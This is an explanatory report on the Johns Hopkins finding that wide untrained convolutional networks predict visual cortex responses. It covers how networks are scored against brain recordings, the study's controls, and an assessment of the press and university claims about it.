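# Untrained convolutional networks and the visual cortex: the Johns Hopkins finding and its evidence

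## The finding, the networks and how they are scored against brains

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into numbers through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. For more than a decade, neuroscientists have used such networks as models of the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. To test a network, they show the same images to it and to a monkey or a person, then measure how well the numbers inside the network predict the brain activity. Engineers had trained nearly all the networks that did well on this test, mostly on large collections of labelled photographs.

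On 13 November 2025 Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael (Mick) Bonner of Johns Hopkins University reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that untrained convolutional networks, whose internal settings keep their random starting values, can predict how monkey and human visual cortex responds to images if the networks are very wide. Transformers and fully connected networks, two other common designs, did much worse when the researchers widened them equally. The Ponce Lab at Harvard Medical School cites the paper as *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. In the lab's commentary, *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (2025), Wang and Ponce present the result as a sign that structure alone can help to explain why models resemble brains. Johns Hopkins issued a release on 1 December 2025, and press coverage of the same paper continued into 2026.

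ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, the fullest press account, reports that the best untrained convolutional networks in some cases matched AlexNet, a well-known trained network from 2012, when scored against recordings from monkeys.

### Why training had the credit

The result was unexpected given earlier work. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, compared trained networks with the part of monkey cortex most closely tied to recognising objects, and found that the networks' representations rivalled the cortex's. At that time, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the brain better. As networks improved, the differences among them shrank. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, tested nine networks of between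 8 and 201 layers and found that they predicted brain responses equally well once trained and fitted to brain data. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* later compared 224 models, including transformers, which scored nearly the same as convolutional networks. Among these models, the choice of training images made the largest difference.

Because the networks' wiring varies but their scores do not, many researchers concluded that the scores must come from something the networks share, most obviously their training on natural images.

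The inference has gaps, though. All nine networks that Storrs and colleagues tested were convolutional, so they also shared much of their wiring, and the researchers suggested that these common properties matter more than the differences. A tie after training also doesn't show that the networks scored equally before it, because training might erase a head start. Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *scaling brain models*, found a similar pattern across more than 600 models, with architectures differing sharply when training was small in scale and the gaps narrowing as it grew.

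Bonner argues, as quoted by ScienceBlog, that if training on massive data were the crucial factor, changing the architecture alone could not produce a brain-like system. This is a sound argument that a high score doesn't require training, but training might still reach the same score by a different route, with almost any architecture. Bonner's laboratory had published evidence for that possibility four months earlier. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) found that networks of very different design learn a common set of dimensions for describing images, and that these dimensions match the human brain best.

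Another possible explanation for the ties, raised explicitly in the 224-model comparison, is that the tests are too lenient to tell good models from better ones. How much weight this explanation deserves depends on how the scoring works, and understanding the scoring requires some knowledge of the networks.

### Weights, layers and training

The basic element of a network is the unit. A unit receives several numbers, multiplies each by a **weight**, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. Yang and Wang (2020), in *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists*, write the operation for a whole group of units as

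r⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

Here r⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ is the list of input numbers, W⁽ˡ⁾ holds the weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ holds the biases and f is the simple function. A **layer** is a group of units that all take their input from the previous group. An image enters the first layer as a list of pixel values.

Vision networks usually use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as f. It passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. For example, a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −3, and no bias has the sum 1 − 3 = −2, so the ReLU gives 0. If the second weight were 1, the sum would be 2 and the ReLU would give 2. The bend at zero is essential because without it, two successive layers would compute W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾x, which is the same as one layer with the combined weights W⁽²⁾W⁽¹⁾, and a hundred layers could compute nothing more than one layer could.

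**Training** is the adjustment of the weights to data. A training program feeds in an example, compares the output with the desired output and changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error. For a single linear unit, the change in a weight is proportional to (target − output) × input. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2 and the target is 3. The output is 1, which is 2 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.4, to 0.9, and the next output is 1.8. In a network with many layers, an algorithm called back-propagation calculates the change for each weight. Storrs and colleagues report that AlexNet has 61 million adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.2 million photographs to sort images into 1,000 categories.

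Before training starts, programmers have the computer set a network's weights at random. An **untrained network** keeps these values, unchanged by any images. It still has an **architecture**, the plan of which units connect to which and what each layer computes. That plan contains information from the people who chose it, even though the weights are random.

### Three architectures

In a **fully connected network**, every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. Each unit in the first layer therefore has 150,528 weights. The architecture does not encode which pixels are adjacent. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way would not make a fully connected network with random weights any worse, because its weights are already assigned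 to pixels at random.

A **convolutional network** uses filters instead. A filter of 3 × 3 pixels on a colour image has 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 weights. The network applies the same 27 weights at every position of the image, which produces a map, called a **channel**, of where the filter responds strongly. A layer has one channel per filter. A first layer of 1,000 filters has 27,000 weights, compared with more than 150 million for 1,000 fully connected units.

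Between convolutions, most of these networks apply **pooling**, which summarises neighbouring responses with one value, such as the largest in each 2 × 2 block. Pooling makes the maps smaller and coarser as the image moves through the network, while designers usually increase the number of channels. It also widens the area of the image on which later units depend. After a 3 × 3 filter, a 2 × 2 pooling step and a second 3 × 3 filter, one unit depends on a region of 8 × 8 pixels, and further layers enlarge the region quickly.

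A **transformer** for images first cuts the picture into patches. In a common version, squares of 16 × 16 pixels divide a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches, each a list of 768 numbers. The network then mixes information among the patches through an operation called attention. For each patch, it computes a score against every other patch, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and builds a new description of the patch by blending all the others in those proportions, which depend on the content of the image. A patch in one corner can therefore use information from the opposite corner in the first layer, which takes many layers in a convolutional network.

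The *inductive bias* of an architecture is the set of assumptions it imposes before training on any data. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes the bias of convolution as compactness and translation invariance, meaning that useful patterns are small and mean the same thing wherever they appear. Those assumptions suit photographs. Transformers impose fewer restrictions, and the *Primer* notes that they outperform convolutional networks on some tasks, including classifying a very large image collection, while convolutional networks do well on smaller collections. One would expect strong assumptions to matter most when there is little data, and an untrained network is the extreme case, with no data at all.

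The **width** of a layer is the number of its channels or units. Press accounts disagree about where the Johns Hopkins team added width. Hille's Baltimore Sun report, *Hopkins neurologist designed artificial intelligence to work like a human brain*, describes a very broad base layer that feeds narrower ones, whereas ScienceBlog places the expansion in the last layer. The team's public code, in akazemian's repository *untrained_models_of_visual_cortex*, confirms ScienceBlog's account. The setting users choose when building the network is the number of filters in the last convolutional layer, and the worked example uses 3,000.

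### The ventral stream

Signals from the retina reach the cortex in the primary visual area, V1, at the back of the head. From there, one major route, the **ventral stream**, runs forward along the underside of the brain through V2 and V4 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT). It supports object recognition. A second route, the dorsal stream, runs upward and plays little part in what follows. Its neurons respond more selectively to motion and spatial layout, according to *STSBench* (2026), a dataset of recordings from that route.

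Neurons further along the ventral stream respond to larger regions of the visual field and to more complicated things. A typical V1 neuron responds to an edge of a certain orientation at one small spot. V2 neurons are sensitive to textures and V4 neurons to pieces of shape. Neurons in IT may respond to a face or a type of object across many positions and sizes. Cadieu and colleagues credit IT with primates' ability to recognise an object at a glance despite changes in its position or background.

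Hand-built models made of filters, rectification and a form of automatic gain control account fairly well for V1 and V2. *Modeling Visual Cortex by Maximizing Layer-wise Multiscale Manifold Capacity* (Yerxa, Chung and Simoncelli, 2026) reports that these models have been hard to extend to V4 and IT, where deep networks currently predict best. IT is therefore a harder test for an untrained network than V1, where a random filter resembling an edge detector would not be very surprising.

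Convolutional networks resemble this anatomy because their design came partly from the study of the brain. Yang and Wang trace both the layered plan and the principle of convolution, in which a network repeats the same local filters across the visual field, to physiologists' studies of animal vision, starting with the work of David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel in the 1960s. The design of a convolutional network therefore reflects decades of neuroscience even when its weights are random and it has had no visual experience.

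### What electrodes and fMRI measure

Most data from monkeys come from electrodes, thin probes in the cortex that record the electrical spikes of one neuron, or of a small cluster near the tip, with millisecond precision. The experimenter shows an image several times, counts the spikes in a short window after each showing and averages the counts, which gives one number per image for each recording site. The samples are small compared with the number of neurons in the brain. Yerxa and colleagues used 102 neurons from V1, 103 from V2 and 211 from V4, and fewer than 500 images for each area.

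In humans, researchers mostly measure brain responses with functional magnetic resonance imaging, or fMRI, which requires no surgery. The scanner detects changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity by several seconds. It divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. In the scans that Storrs and colleagues used, a voxel measured 2 mm on each side and the scanner took a full set of measurements every 2.18 seconds, while a new image appeared every 3 seconds. The blood responses to successive images overlap, so analysts fit a model of the time course to separate them and estimate each voxel's response to each image.

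The human data for the Johns Hopkins study came from the Natural Scenes Dataset (NSD), which contains fMRI recordings of eight people who together viewed about 73,000 natural images. According to Kazemian's repository, the data used 1.8 mm voxels, and responses were standardised within each scanning session, then averaged over repeated showings of the same image.

A voxel of this size contains hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model that predicts its response is predicting their pooled activity. The model can do this accurately while being wrong about many of the individual neurons. A network that scores well on one kind of recording may not necessarily score well on the other, and a difference between a monkey result and a human result may come from the recording method as much as from the species.

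### Encoding models

A layer of a network may have thousands of units, and no unit corresponds to any particular neuron. To compare the network with a brain, researchers fit an **encoding model**, a linear map that predicts the brain's responses to images from the network's responses to the same images.

1. Show a set of images to the animal or person and record one response per image from a neuron or voxel. These responses form the list y.
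2. Run the same images through the network and collect the values of all units in one layer. These values are the network's *features*. They form a table X with one row per image and one column per feature.
3. Set some of the images aside for testing.
4. With the remaining images, find a list of weights w, one for each feature, such that the weighted sum of features Xw comes close to y.
5. Apply the same w to the features of the test images to predict the responses to them.
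6. Compute the correlation between predicted and measured responses on the test images. This is the **encoding score**.

The analyst repeats this for every neuron or voxel and reports an average, or the median in the case of Yerxa and colleagues.

Step 4 needs care. A wide network often has more features than there are images, and then infinitely many choices of w reproduce the fitting data perfectly, noise included. Most of them predict new images badly. The standard remedy is ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, state the objective, which for one neuron is to choose the w that minimises

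‖Xw − y‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term is the squared error of the fit and the second is the squared size of the weights, multiplied by a constant λ that the analyst sets. Where the sum is smallest its derivative is zero, which gives (XᵀX + λI)w = Xᵀy, and hence

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy

I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding λI also guarantees that the inverse exists when features outnumber images.

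Suppose there is one feature and three images, with feature values x = (−1, 0, 1), measured responses y = (−2, 0, 2), and λ = 2. Then XᵀX = 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 and Xᵀy = 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, so w = 4 / (2 + 2) = 1. The ridge penalty has halved the weight, since without it w would have been 2, which fits the three points exactly.

Suppose three new images have feature values (0, 1, 2) and the neuron's measured responses to them are (0, 1, 1). With w = 1, the predictions equal the feature values. The predictions have mean 1 and the responses have mean 2/3, so the deviations from the mean are (−1, 0, 1) and (−2/3, 1/3, 1/3). Their products add up to 1. Dividing this sum by the product of the two lists' lengths, √2 and √(2/3), gives a score of about 0.87.

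With w = 2, the predictions are (0, 2, 4) and the score is still 0.87, because correlation ignores overall scale. Canatar and colleagues use a measure that depends on scale, the squared error divided by the squared size of the responses. By that measure, the ridge prediction has an error of 0.5 and the prediction without a penalty has an error of 5, even though both have a correlation of 0.87.

With many features, the penalty does affect the correlation, because it shrinks some patterns of features more than others. A pattern with total squared variation s² across the images keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of its unpenalised weight. In the example, s² was 2 and the pattern kept half its weight, whereas a pattern with s² = 98 would have kept 98%. Ridge regression therefore relies mainly on the patterns that vary most across images, and a network scores well when those patterns predict the brain's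 responses.

Scoring methods differ between laboratories. Yerxa and colleagues use partial least squares, which first compresses the features into 25 combinations, and test on several splits of the images. Canatar and colleagues use ridge regression with a very small penalty, fit on 60% of the images and tested on the rest. They found that the two methods rank models in much the same order. They also fitted a separate encoding model for each of 516 layers or stages in 32 networks. Early stages tended to predict V1 best and late stages IT, which matches the order of these areas in the brain.

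Testing on new images guards against a map that has merely memorised noise. It does not address the objection of Yerxa and colleagues that thousands of model units combined to predict one neuron can act as an all-purpose approximation that reveals little about how the neuron works. Ordinary test images may also fail to distinguish between models that differ. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), researchers used models to synthesise images that should drive a monkey's neuron to chosen firing rates. Models that had tied at prediction performed differently on this task.

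### Representational similarity analysis

The other common method, **representational similarity analysis** (RSA), compares two systems by which images evoke similar responses in each, without fitting a map between them. *Dynamics of scene representations in the human brain* applied RSA to a network trained on scenes and states the principle that if two images evoke similar responses in the model, they should also evoke similar responses in the brain.

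For each pair of images, the analyst computes how much the two response patterns differ, first in the network and then in the brain. The RSA score is the correlation between the two resulting tables of dissimilarities. Storrs and colleagues had 62 images, which make 1,891 pairs.

The three test images from the example above show how an RSA score can differ from an encoding score. For the first–second, first–third and second–third pairs, the feature values (0, 1, 2) are 1, 2 and 1 apart, and the brain responses (0, 1, 1) are 1, 1 and 0 apart. These two lists of distances correlate at 0.5, compared with an encoding score of 0.87. The encoding score is high because the response tends to rise with the feature. The RSA score is lower because the neuron responds equally to the second and third images, while the network distinguishes them.

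Encoding models and plain RSA also differ in how they treat the proportions of a network's features. Storrs and colleagues give the example of two networks that both contain detectors for edges of every orientation, one in equal numbers and the other mostly for a single orientation. An encoding model can correct the imbalance by giving the rarer detectors larger weights. Plain RSA doesn't reweight features, so the unbalanced network scores poorly for having the right features in the wrong proportions. The correction is appropriate for asking what information a layer contains, but not for asking whether the layer as it stands is organised like cortex. Some researchers compromise by fitting a modest reweighting before they apply RSA.

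This report uses **brain alignment** as the general word for a network's score against brain data by either method.

### The noise ceiling

A neuron responds slightly differently each time the same image appears, and a scanner adds its own noise, so even a perfect model would fall short of a correlation of 1. The **noise ceiling** is an estimate of the best score any model could reach given this noise.

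One way to estimate the noise ceiling is to show the same images repeatedly. Suppose an experimenter splits the repeats into two sets, averages the responses within each, and finds that the two averages correlate at 0.64 across images. A perfect model would then correlate with either average at √0.64 = 0.8, so a model that scores 0.6 has reached three quarters of the possible score. Averaging both sets together removes more noise and raises the ceiling to about 0.88, which is one reason laboratories average over repeats before fitting a model.

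Some papers report the raw correlation and others divide it by the ceiling, so scores from two papers may not be comparable even if both are called correlations. Dividing by the ceiling does not make scores comparable across all recordings either. With a linear map for each subject, Gokce and colleagues obtained corrected scores of 0.80 on a set of monkey electrode recordings, 0.69 on the NSD and 0.25 on one set of human scalp recordings. It is safe to compare models scored on the same data with the same procedure.

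### What "untrained" covers

An encoding model for an untrained network computes features with random weights, then maps them to brain responses using weights fitted to recordings of the same neurons or voxels whose responses it predicts. The network is described in Kazemian's repository as "learning-free", which is accurate for the network but would be misleading for the whole procedure. With 3,000 channels in the last layer, the map would have 3,000 fitted weights for every neuron even if each channel supplied only one number.

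The fitted part strongly affects the score. Storrs and colleagues measured the effects of training and fitting separately and found that fitting to brain data improved the match with human IT by 124%, a larger proportional gain than training the networks had brought. Gokce and colleagues varied the amount of training, the amount of further tuning on brain data and the number of image–response pairs available for fitting the map. Increasing the number of pairs produced the largest and most reliable gains.

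The readout cannot explain the Johns Hopkins result on its own. The transformers and fully connected networks had fitted maps too, and according to ScienceBlog they scored well below the convolutional networks even with matching numbers of features. A linear map is also limited in what it can add. For example, if a neuron fires only when exactly one of two features is present, no weighted sum of those features predicts it better than chance. If a linear map succeeds on such a neuron, some feature in the layer must already have combined the two in a nonlinear way. The fit selects and weights the features that happen to be useful from a large random collection.

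The finding is therefore a claim about what random convolutional features contain. It does not show that an untrained network, left as it is, is organised like cortex. ScienceBlog reports that the authors do not claim the cortex works as a bank of random features.

Data can still enter an "untrained" model in two smaller ways. The first is through the choice of architecture. According to the Baltimore Sun, the team built dozens of architectures and then tested them against brain activity. Picking the best design by its brain score would be a mild form of fitting, though far weaker than adjusting millions of weights. The second is through normalisation, a step in many networks that rescales a layer's responses by their typical mean and spread. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026) includes two untrained versions of the same small convolutional network, one with the mean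 and spread left at their default values and one with them measured on 50 batches of images. The weights are random in both, yet according to the paper's full title, whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation convention.

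## The Johns Hopkins experiment: design, scores and controls

### The expansion model

Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner built their study around an untrained convolutional network they call the *expansion model*. In Kazemian's repository, they describe its design as compression in space combined with expansion in features. The version they offer to other researchers has five convolutional layers. It turns each colour image (224 × 224 pixels in the worked example) into a single list of numbers that an encoding model can map to brain responses.

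Compression in space means the maps shrink from layer to layer as pooling merges neighbouring responses. Expansion in features means the number of channels grows. Suppose, for illustration, that a 2 × 2 pooling step follows each of the five layers. The side of the map then falls from 224 to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. With 3,000 channels, the last layer would produce 7 × 7 × 3,000 = 147,000 numbers, nearly as many as the 150,528 in the original image. But it would have 3,000 numbers at each of 49 positions, instead of three at each of 50,176, so it would describe each region in more detail but locate things less precisely.

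A similar exchange occurs along the ventral stream, where from V1 to IT neurons respond to larger regions of the visual field and more complicated features. The response of a unit in the network's fifth layer depends on a large part of the image, and pooling makes it fairly insensitive to small shifts. The wiring produces both properties without learning.

The filters are random, so each one in the first layer responds to a chance arrangement of colour, light and dark. A few of these arrangements resemble an edge or a blob, but most resemble nothing in particular. Each filter in the second layer responds to a random combination of first-layer responses, and by the fifth layer the pattern that most strongly activates a channel may be impossible to describe in words. The encoding model then predicts the response of a given neuron or voxel from a weighted sum of these channels, with the weights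 fitted to that neuron or voxel.

*Toward a computational neuroscience of visual cortex without deep learning*, a 2023 conference abstract in the *Journal of Vision*, describes what looks like a forerunner of this network. Its basic module is a convolution followed by max pooling, which keeps the largest response in each neighbourhood, and copies of the module stack into a deep hierarchy. The abstract favours random filters because a trained network provides only features that were useful for one task on one set of images, and neurons in higher visual areas may respond to others. Thousands of random filters sample possible features without that restriction, and the regression shows which of them predict a neuron's responses.

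### Widening the last layer

The team widened the last layer by orders of magnitude, according to ScienceBlog. Bonner told Hille that, by the traditional wisdom of AI design, such a wide layer should bring no additional benefit.

The network is untrained, so each filter in the last layer is an independent random draw. If the earlier layers stay the same, going from 300 filters to 3,000 keeps the original 300 features and adds 2,700 new ones. Widening an early layer, by contrast, would change the input to every later layer. A score that rises with the width of the last layer therefore reflects only the larger number of random features.

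An untrained network is also easy to widen, because the added weights don't need training. The main constraint is memory. The authors put peak memory use for reproducing their main results at about 18 GB on a graphics processor, which a single workstation can supply.

The team also built fully connected networks and vision transformers with random weights, and expanded their last layers to the same number of features. If the number of features available to the regression were all that mattered, all three architectures should have improved similarly.

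Networks with the same number of features still differ in other ways. The successful convolutional networks combined local filters repeated across the image, pooling, growing numbers of channels and a nonlinear function. If they score higher than a transformer, something in this combination helps, but the comparison doesn't show which part. The team used separate controls to distinguish the parts' effects.

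### The recordings

The monkey data came from a 2015 study of object recognition by Majaj, Hong and colleagues. The recordings are now part of Brain-Score, a public collection of tests for models of the brain. *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream* (Gokce and Schrimpf, 2024) used the same benchmark and gives its size as 2,560 images, with responses from 88 electrodes in V4 and 168 in IT. ScienceBlog describes the data as single-unit activity, meaning the spikes of individual neurons, but an electrode in this kind of array often picks up several neurons at once, so "recording site" is a safer term. The Johns Hopkins team averaged each site's responses over repeated showings of an image.

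Gokce and Schrimpf fitted their linear maps on 90% of the images and tested them on the remaining 10%. They did this ten times, with 2,304 images for fitting each time. The expansion model with 3,000 channels has more features than that, so separate test images are essential.

The human data came from the NSD. *Multidimensional Feature Tuning in Category Selective Areas of Human Visual Cortex*, another study that used the dataset, describes how the researchers collected it. Each of the eight participants viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs of natural scenes, three times each, over 30 to 40 sessions. Each image appeared for 3 seconds, followed by a 1-second gap. Participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen and reported whether they had seen the image before. The scanner's magnetic field was 7 tesla, much stronger than that of ordinary hospital machines.

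Both studies used the same processed version of these data, in which software had fitted a separate time course to each voxel and removed some of the noise. The Johns Hopkins team compared its networks with three parts of visual cortex, which ScienceBlog lists as early, midventral and high-level ventral.

A later paper from the laboratory shows roughly how such a test runs on the NSD. In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) fitted encoding models on about 9,000 images, roughly four times as many as the monkey benchmark allows for fitting. They tested the models on about 1,000 other images and scored them by correlation.

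### Scores by area

All three architectures predicted cortical responses better as their last layers grew. According to ScienceBlog, the fully connected networks and transformers gained only a little, while the convolutional networks gained far more. The convolutional networks predicted responses substantially better than the other two architectures in both monkeys and humans.

In monkey IT, the best untrained convolutional networks in some cases rivalled the scores of AlexNet, which had been trained on labelled ImageNet photographs. They approached AlexNet's scores in human early visual cortex and reached about 70% of its performance in the higher ventral areas of the human brain.

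The 70% figure is relative to AlexNet's score, and AlexNet itself predicts only part of the response. The figure also depends on the unit of the scores. If they are correlations, as in the laboratory's later work, the difference is larger when measured as explained variance, which is the square of the correlation. For example, if AlexNet had a correlation of 0.50 in some region, it would explain 25% of the variance in the responses. A network at 70% of that score would have a correlation of 0.35 and explain about 12%, roughly half as much.

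The untrained networks nearly tied with AlexNet on monkey IT but fell well short of it on the higher ventral areas of the human brain, even though these regions occupy similar places at the far end of the ventral stream. ScienceBlog suggests that meaning and feedback (signals from later areas back to earlier ones) probably matter more in the human data.

The recording methods make it plausible that feedback contributes. Electrode studies usually count spikes in a short window, which leaves little time for feedback to arrive. An fMRI response, however, covers several seconds, and NSD participants spent those seconds deciding whether they remembered the picture.

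However, feedback cannot explain AlexNet's lead, because AlexNet, like the expansion model, passes signals only forward, from the first layer to the last. Whatever AlexNet predicts better must be something that a one-way network can compute from the image. Information about the kinds of things in a photograph is a likely candidate, since AlexNet, unlike the expansion model, learned to name a thousand kinds.

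The images may also have contributed. The monkeys saw pictures from an object recognition experiment, whereas the human participants saw everyday scenes containing many objects. Because the two experiments differed in species, images and recording method, no one can tell from the scores which difference was responsible. Testing the same networks on monkey recordings and human scans made with the same images would separate the effect of the images from the effects of species and recording method.

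### What a tie with AlexNet means

The university's release said the untrained convolutional networks rivalled conventional AI systems, based on a comparison with AlexNet, a 2012 network trained on 1.2 million photographs. Many recent systems are trained on billions of images, and newer networks recognise objects much more accurately. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that an untrained network rivals a current AI system at any task such systems are built to do.

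For predicting the brain, AlexNet's age matters less. Gokce and Schrimpf found that brain alignment levels off as networks and datasets grow. They fitted the curve

S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

where S is the alignment score, with 1 as the best possible value, and C is the amount of computation spent on training, in units of 10¹³ arithmetic operations. At C = 10⁶ the formula gives 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.11 = 0.42. Ten times as much computation raises the score only to 0.44, and no amount takes it past 0.48.

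This makes the result in monkey IT more impressive than AlexNet's age suggests, because a network that ties with AlexNet on this kind of test may not be far behind much newer ones. It also makes the tie weaker evidence, because a test on which ten times the computation adds 0.02 does not separate good models well, and two networks can score similarly on it while differing in important ways.

The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of training, because AlexNet differs from the expansion model in its layers, filters and width as well as its training. The missing 30% in higher human areas could come from the lack of training, a less suitable architecture or both. To measure the contribution of training alone, researchers need to compare trained and untrained copies of the same network.

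Two networks with equal scores may predict different parts of the response. The team's code includes a script for variance partitioning on the monkey data, which can detect this. An analyst fits one regression with network A's features, one with network B's, and one with both. Suppose A and B each explain 40% of the variance. If the combined regression also explains 40%, the two networks predict the same part of the response. If it explains 60%, each network explains 20% that the other does not, and only 20% is common to both. An untrained network that predicted the same part of IT's responses as AlexNet would be much stronger evidence that architecture accounts for AlexNet's success. ScienceBlog reports the two networks' scores but not their overlap.

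### Removing the nonlinearity

The team first removed the ReLU to test which parts of the convolutional architecture mattered. The encoding scores dropped sharply, and widening the last layer no longer raised them.

Without the ReLU, the network still has the same number of channels, a similar number of random weights and the same number of weights in the fitted map. If a flexible regression alone had produced the high scores, it should have produced them here too. The control rules out that explanation, and also the possibility that local filters and pooling are enough without the ReLU.

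It makes sense that extra width doesn't help without the ReLU, because additional linear filters mostly produce mixtures of inputs that the encoding model could already make itself. With the ReLU, each additional filter can respond to a combination of inputs in a way that no weighted sum of the other filters reproduces.

Removing the ReLU does not show that this particular function is essential, since another nonlinearity might work as well. The repository has separate scripts for comparing nonlinearities, comparing ways of drawing the random weights, and removing parts of the model one at a time. These analyses address a reasonable worry that any single random network succeeds only because of one particular combination of design choices. Descriptions of the study published outside the journal concentrate on the main controls.

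### Scrambling the pixels

In another control, the team rearranged the pixels so that each filter sampled points scattered across the image instead of a connected patch. The scores fell again, and widening the network raised them less.

If the pixels are rearranged in the same way for every image, no information is lost, because the rearrangement can be reversed. A convolutional network still does worse, unlike a fully connected one, because its filters now combine largely unrelated pixels. In an ordinary photograph, adjacent pixels usually belong to the same surface or to the edge between two surfaces, so even a random local filter can respond to an edge or a texture. Nine pixels from distant parts of the photograph rarely form such a pattern.

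This control shows that the number of layers, the number of channels and the ReLU are not enough to explain the scores, because the scrambled version has all of these. The network also needs images whose local structure matches the local reach of its filters.

However, scrambling the pixels affects more than locality. A pattern no longer means the same thing in every position, so repeating a filter across the image makes less sense, and pooling merges neighbours that no longer resemble each other. Testing a network whose local filters differ from one position to the next would help separate the value of locality from the value of repetition. The control supports the combination of local filters, repetition and pooling, but does not show how much each contributes.

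Bonner told Hille, in simple terms, that each artificial neuron takes input from only one part of an image, "like a single pixel", and that this constraint already breaks up images in a useful way. The comparison with a pixel is loose, because a filter that covered only one pixel could detect colour and brightness but not edges, and the scrambling control depends on the relations among pixels within a patch.

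### Reducing the features to principal components

In a layer with thousands of channels, some may carry overlapping information. If two channels always rise and fall together, one number can represent both. Principal component analysis finds such redundancies by replacing the original channels with weighted combinations of them, called components. The first component is the combination that varies most across images, and each later component is the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

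The team reduced the features of its wide convolutional networks in this way and found that fewer components preserved most of the encoding performance. According to ScienceBlog, this is evidence that the gain comes from how width changes the representation of natural images, not from the number of units itself.

The result makes overfitting less of a concern. If, for example, 300 components predicted nearly as well as 3,000 features, the regression would need only 300 weights for each recording site, and the other 2,700 could not explain its success. The useful information lies mostly in the directions along which the network's responses vary most, which ridge regression also penalises least.

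The extra width still matters because the team calculated the components from the wide layer. A narrow random layer contains only a small selection of features, and its strongest components may be different. Why a large random selection settles into a smaller set of useful directions is a mathematical question.

Principal components depend on data even when the network is untrained, because the analyst finds them by running images through the network and measuring which responses vary together. This is harmless when the components are only used to check a finished network. Passi and colleagues later used the same calculation for learning, with the components at each layer setting the weights of the next stage. The random network and its components are therefore not quite the same model, and only the random network can be called "learning-free".

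### Classifying scenes

In the remaining test, the team trained a linear classifier on the features of its best untrained convolutional model to sort photographs from Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 categories. The classifier did far worse with these features than with those of AlexNet. Like an encoding model, a linear classifier can only weight and add the features it receives, so the poor result means that weighted sums of the expansion model's features do not distinguish the scenes well.

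The expansion model has a high brain score in monkey IT, although it is not good at recognising scenes. This rules out the explanation, suggested by early comparisons of trained networks, that brain alignment follows from being good at recognition. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, similarly found that trained networks' accuracy on their own training tasks did not follow the same pattern as their brain alignment.

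The weak classification also casts doubt on how completely the network captures IT. The title of the 2015 paper behind the monkey data states that simple weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predict how well people recognise objects. Now suppose that the expansion model predicted IT perfectly. Each IT response would then be a weighted sum of the model's features. A weighted sum of IT responses would be a weighted sum of weighted sums, which is again a weighted sum of the model's features. In symbols, if r = Wx gives the IT responses r from the features x, and v · r gives the evidence for a category, then

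v · r = v · (Wx) = (Wᵀv) · x

A linear classifier on the model's features could therefore recognise objects as well as one on IT itself.

Neither the expansion model nor AlexNet predicts IT perfectly, and their errors could lie in different responses. Two networks can have the same average correlation with IT even if one fails to predict responses that matter for telling categories apart and the other fails on responses that matter less. AlexNet's training strongly favored keeping the information that separates categories, but the average encoding score gives that information no more weight than other variation of the same size.

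Scenes differ from the isolated objects that studies of IT often use, so the Places365 result is only indirect evidence about object recognition. But it fits the human brain scores, where the untrained networks fell furthest behind AlexNet in the higher ventral areas. Much of the response in those areas reflects differences among kinds of objects and scenes.

### The release, the press and the commentary

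The release's statement that the untrained networks rivalled conventional AI systems is accurate for the best networks in monkey IT, and roughly right for early visual cortex in humans, if "conventional AI systems" means AlexNet and "rivalled" refers to predicting recorded activity. It is too strong for the higher areas of the human brain, where a score of about 70% is clearly worse, and it is wrong for classifying scenes.

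Newspaper coverage further distorted the comparison. Hille wrote that the model performed as well as "untrained conventional AI systems" that had seen millions or billions of images in training, which is contradictory. The sentence makes sense only if "untrained" is removed from the quoted phrase, and even then it implies a comparison with much newer and larger systems than the one the team used. Bonner also told Hille that the broad layer gives a huge boost in the ability "to predict human thinking", but the team predicted only how visual cortex responds to pictures.

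In the release, Bonner contrasts the hundreds of billions of dollars that companies spend on data and computing with how little data people need to learn to see, and suggests that a better blueprint might dramatically accelerate learning. The experiment did not test this, because the team kept the convolutional weights at their random values throughout and so could not observe how quickly the expansion model learns.

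The 2023 abstract made a broader claim than the 2025 results support. It called the view that training on useful tasks explains the success of convolutional networks "incorrect" and said that architectural and statistical factors primarily account for it. It also said that the random-filter model competes with standard trained networks on both monkey recordings and human fMRI. In the later comparison with AlexNet, the untrained model was competitive in monkey IT, came close in human early visual cortex, and did considerably worse in higher human areas.

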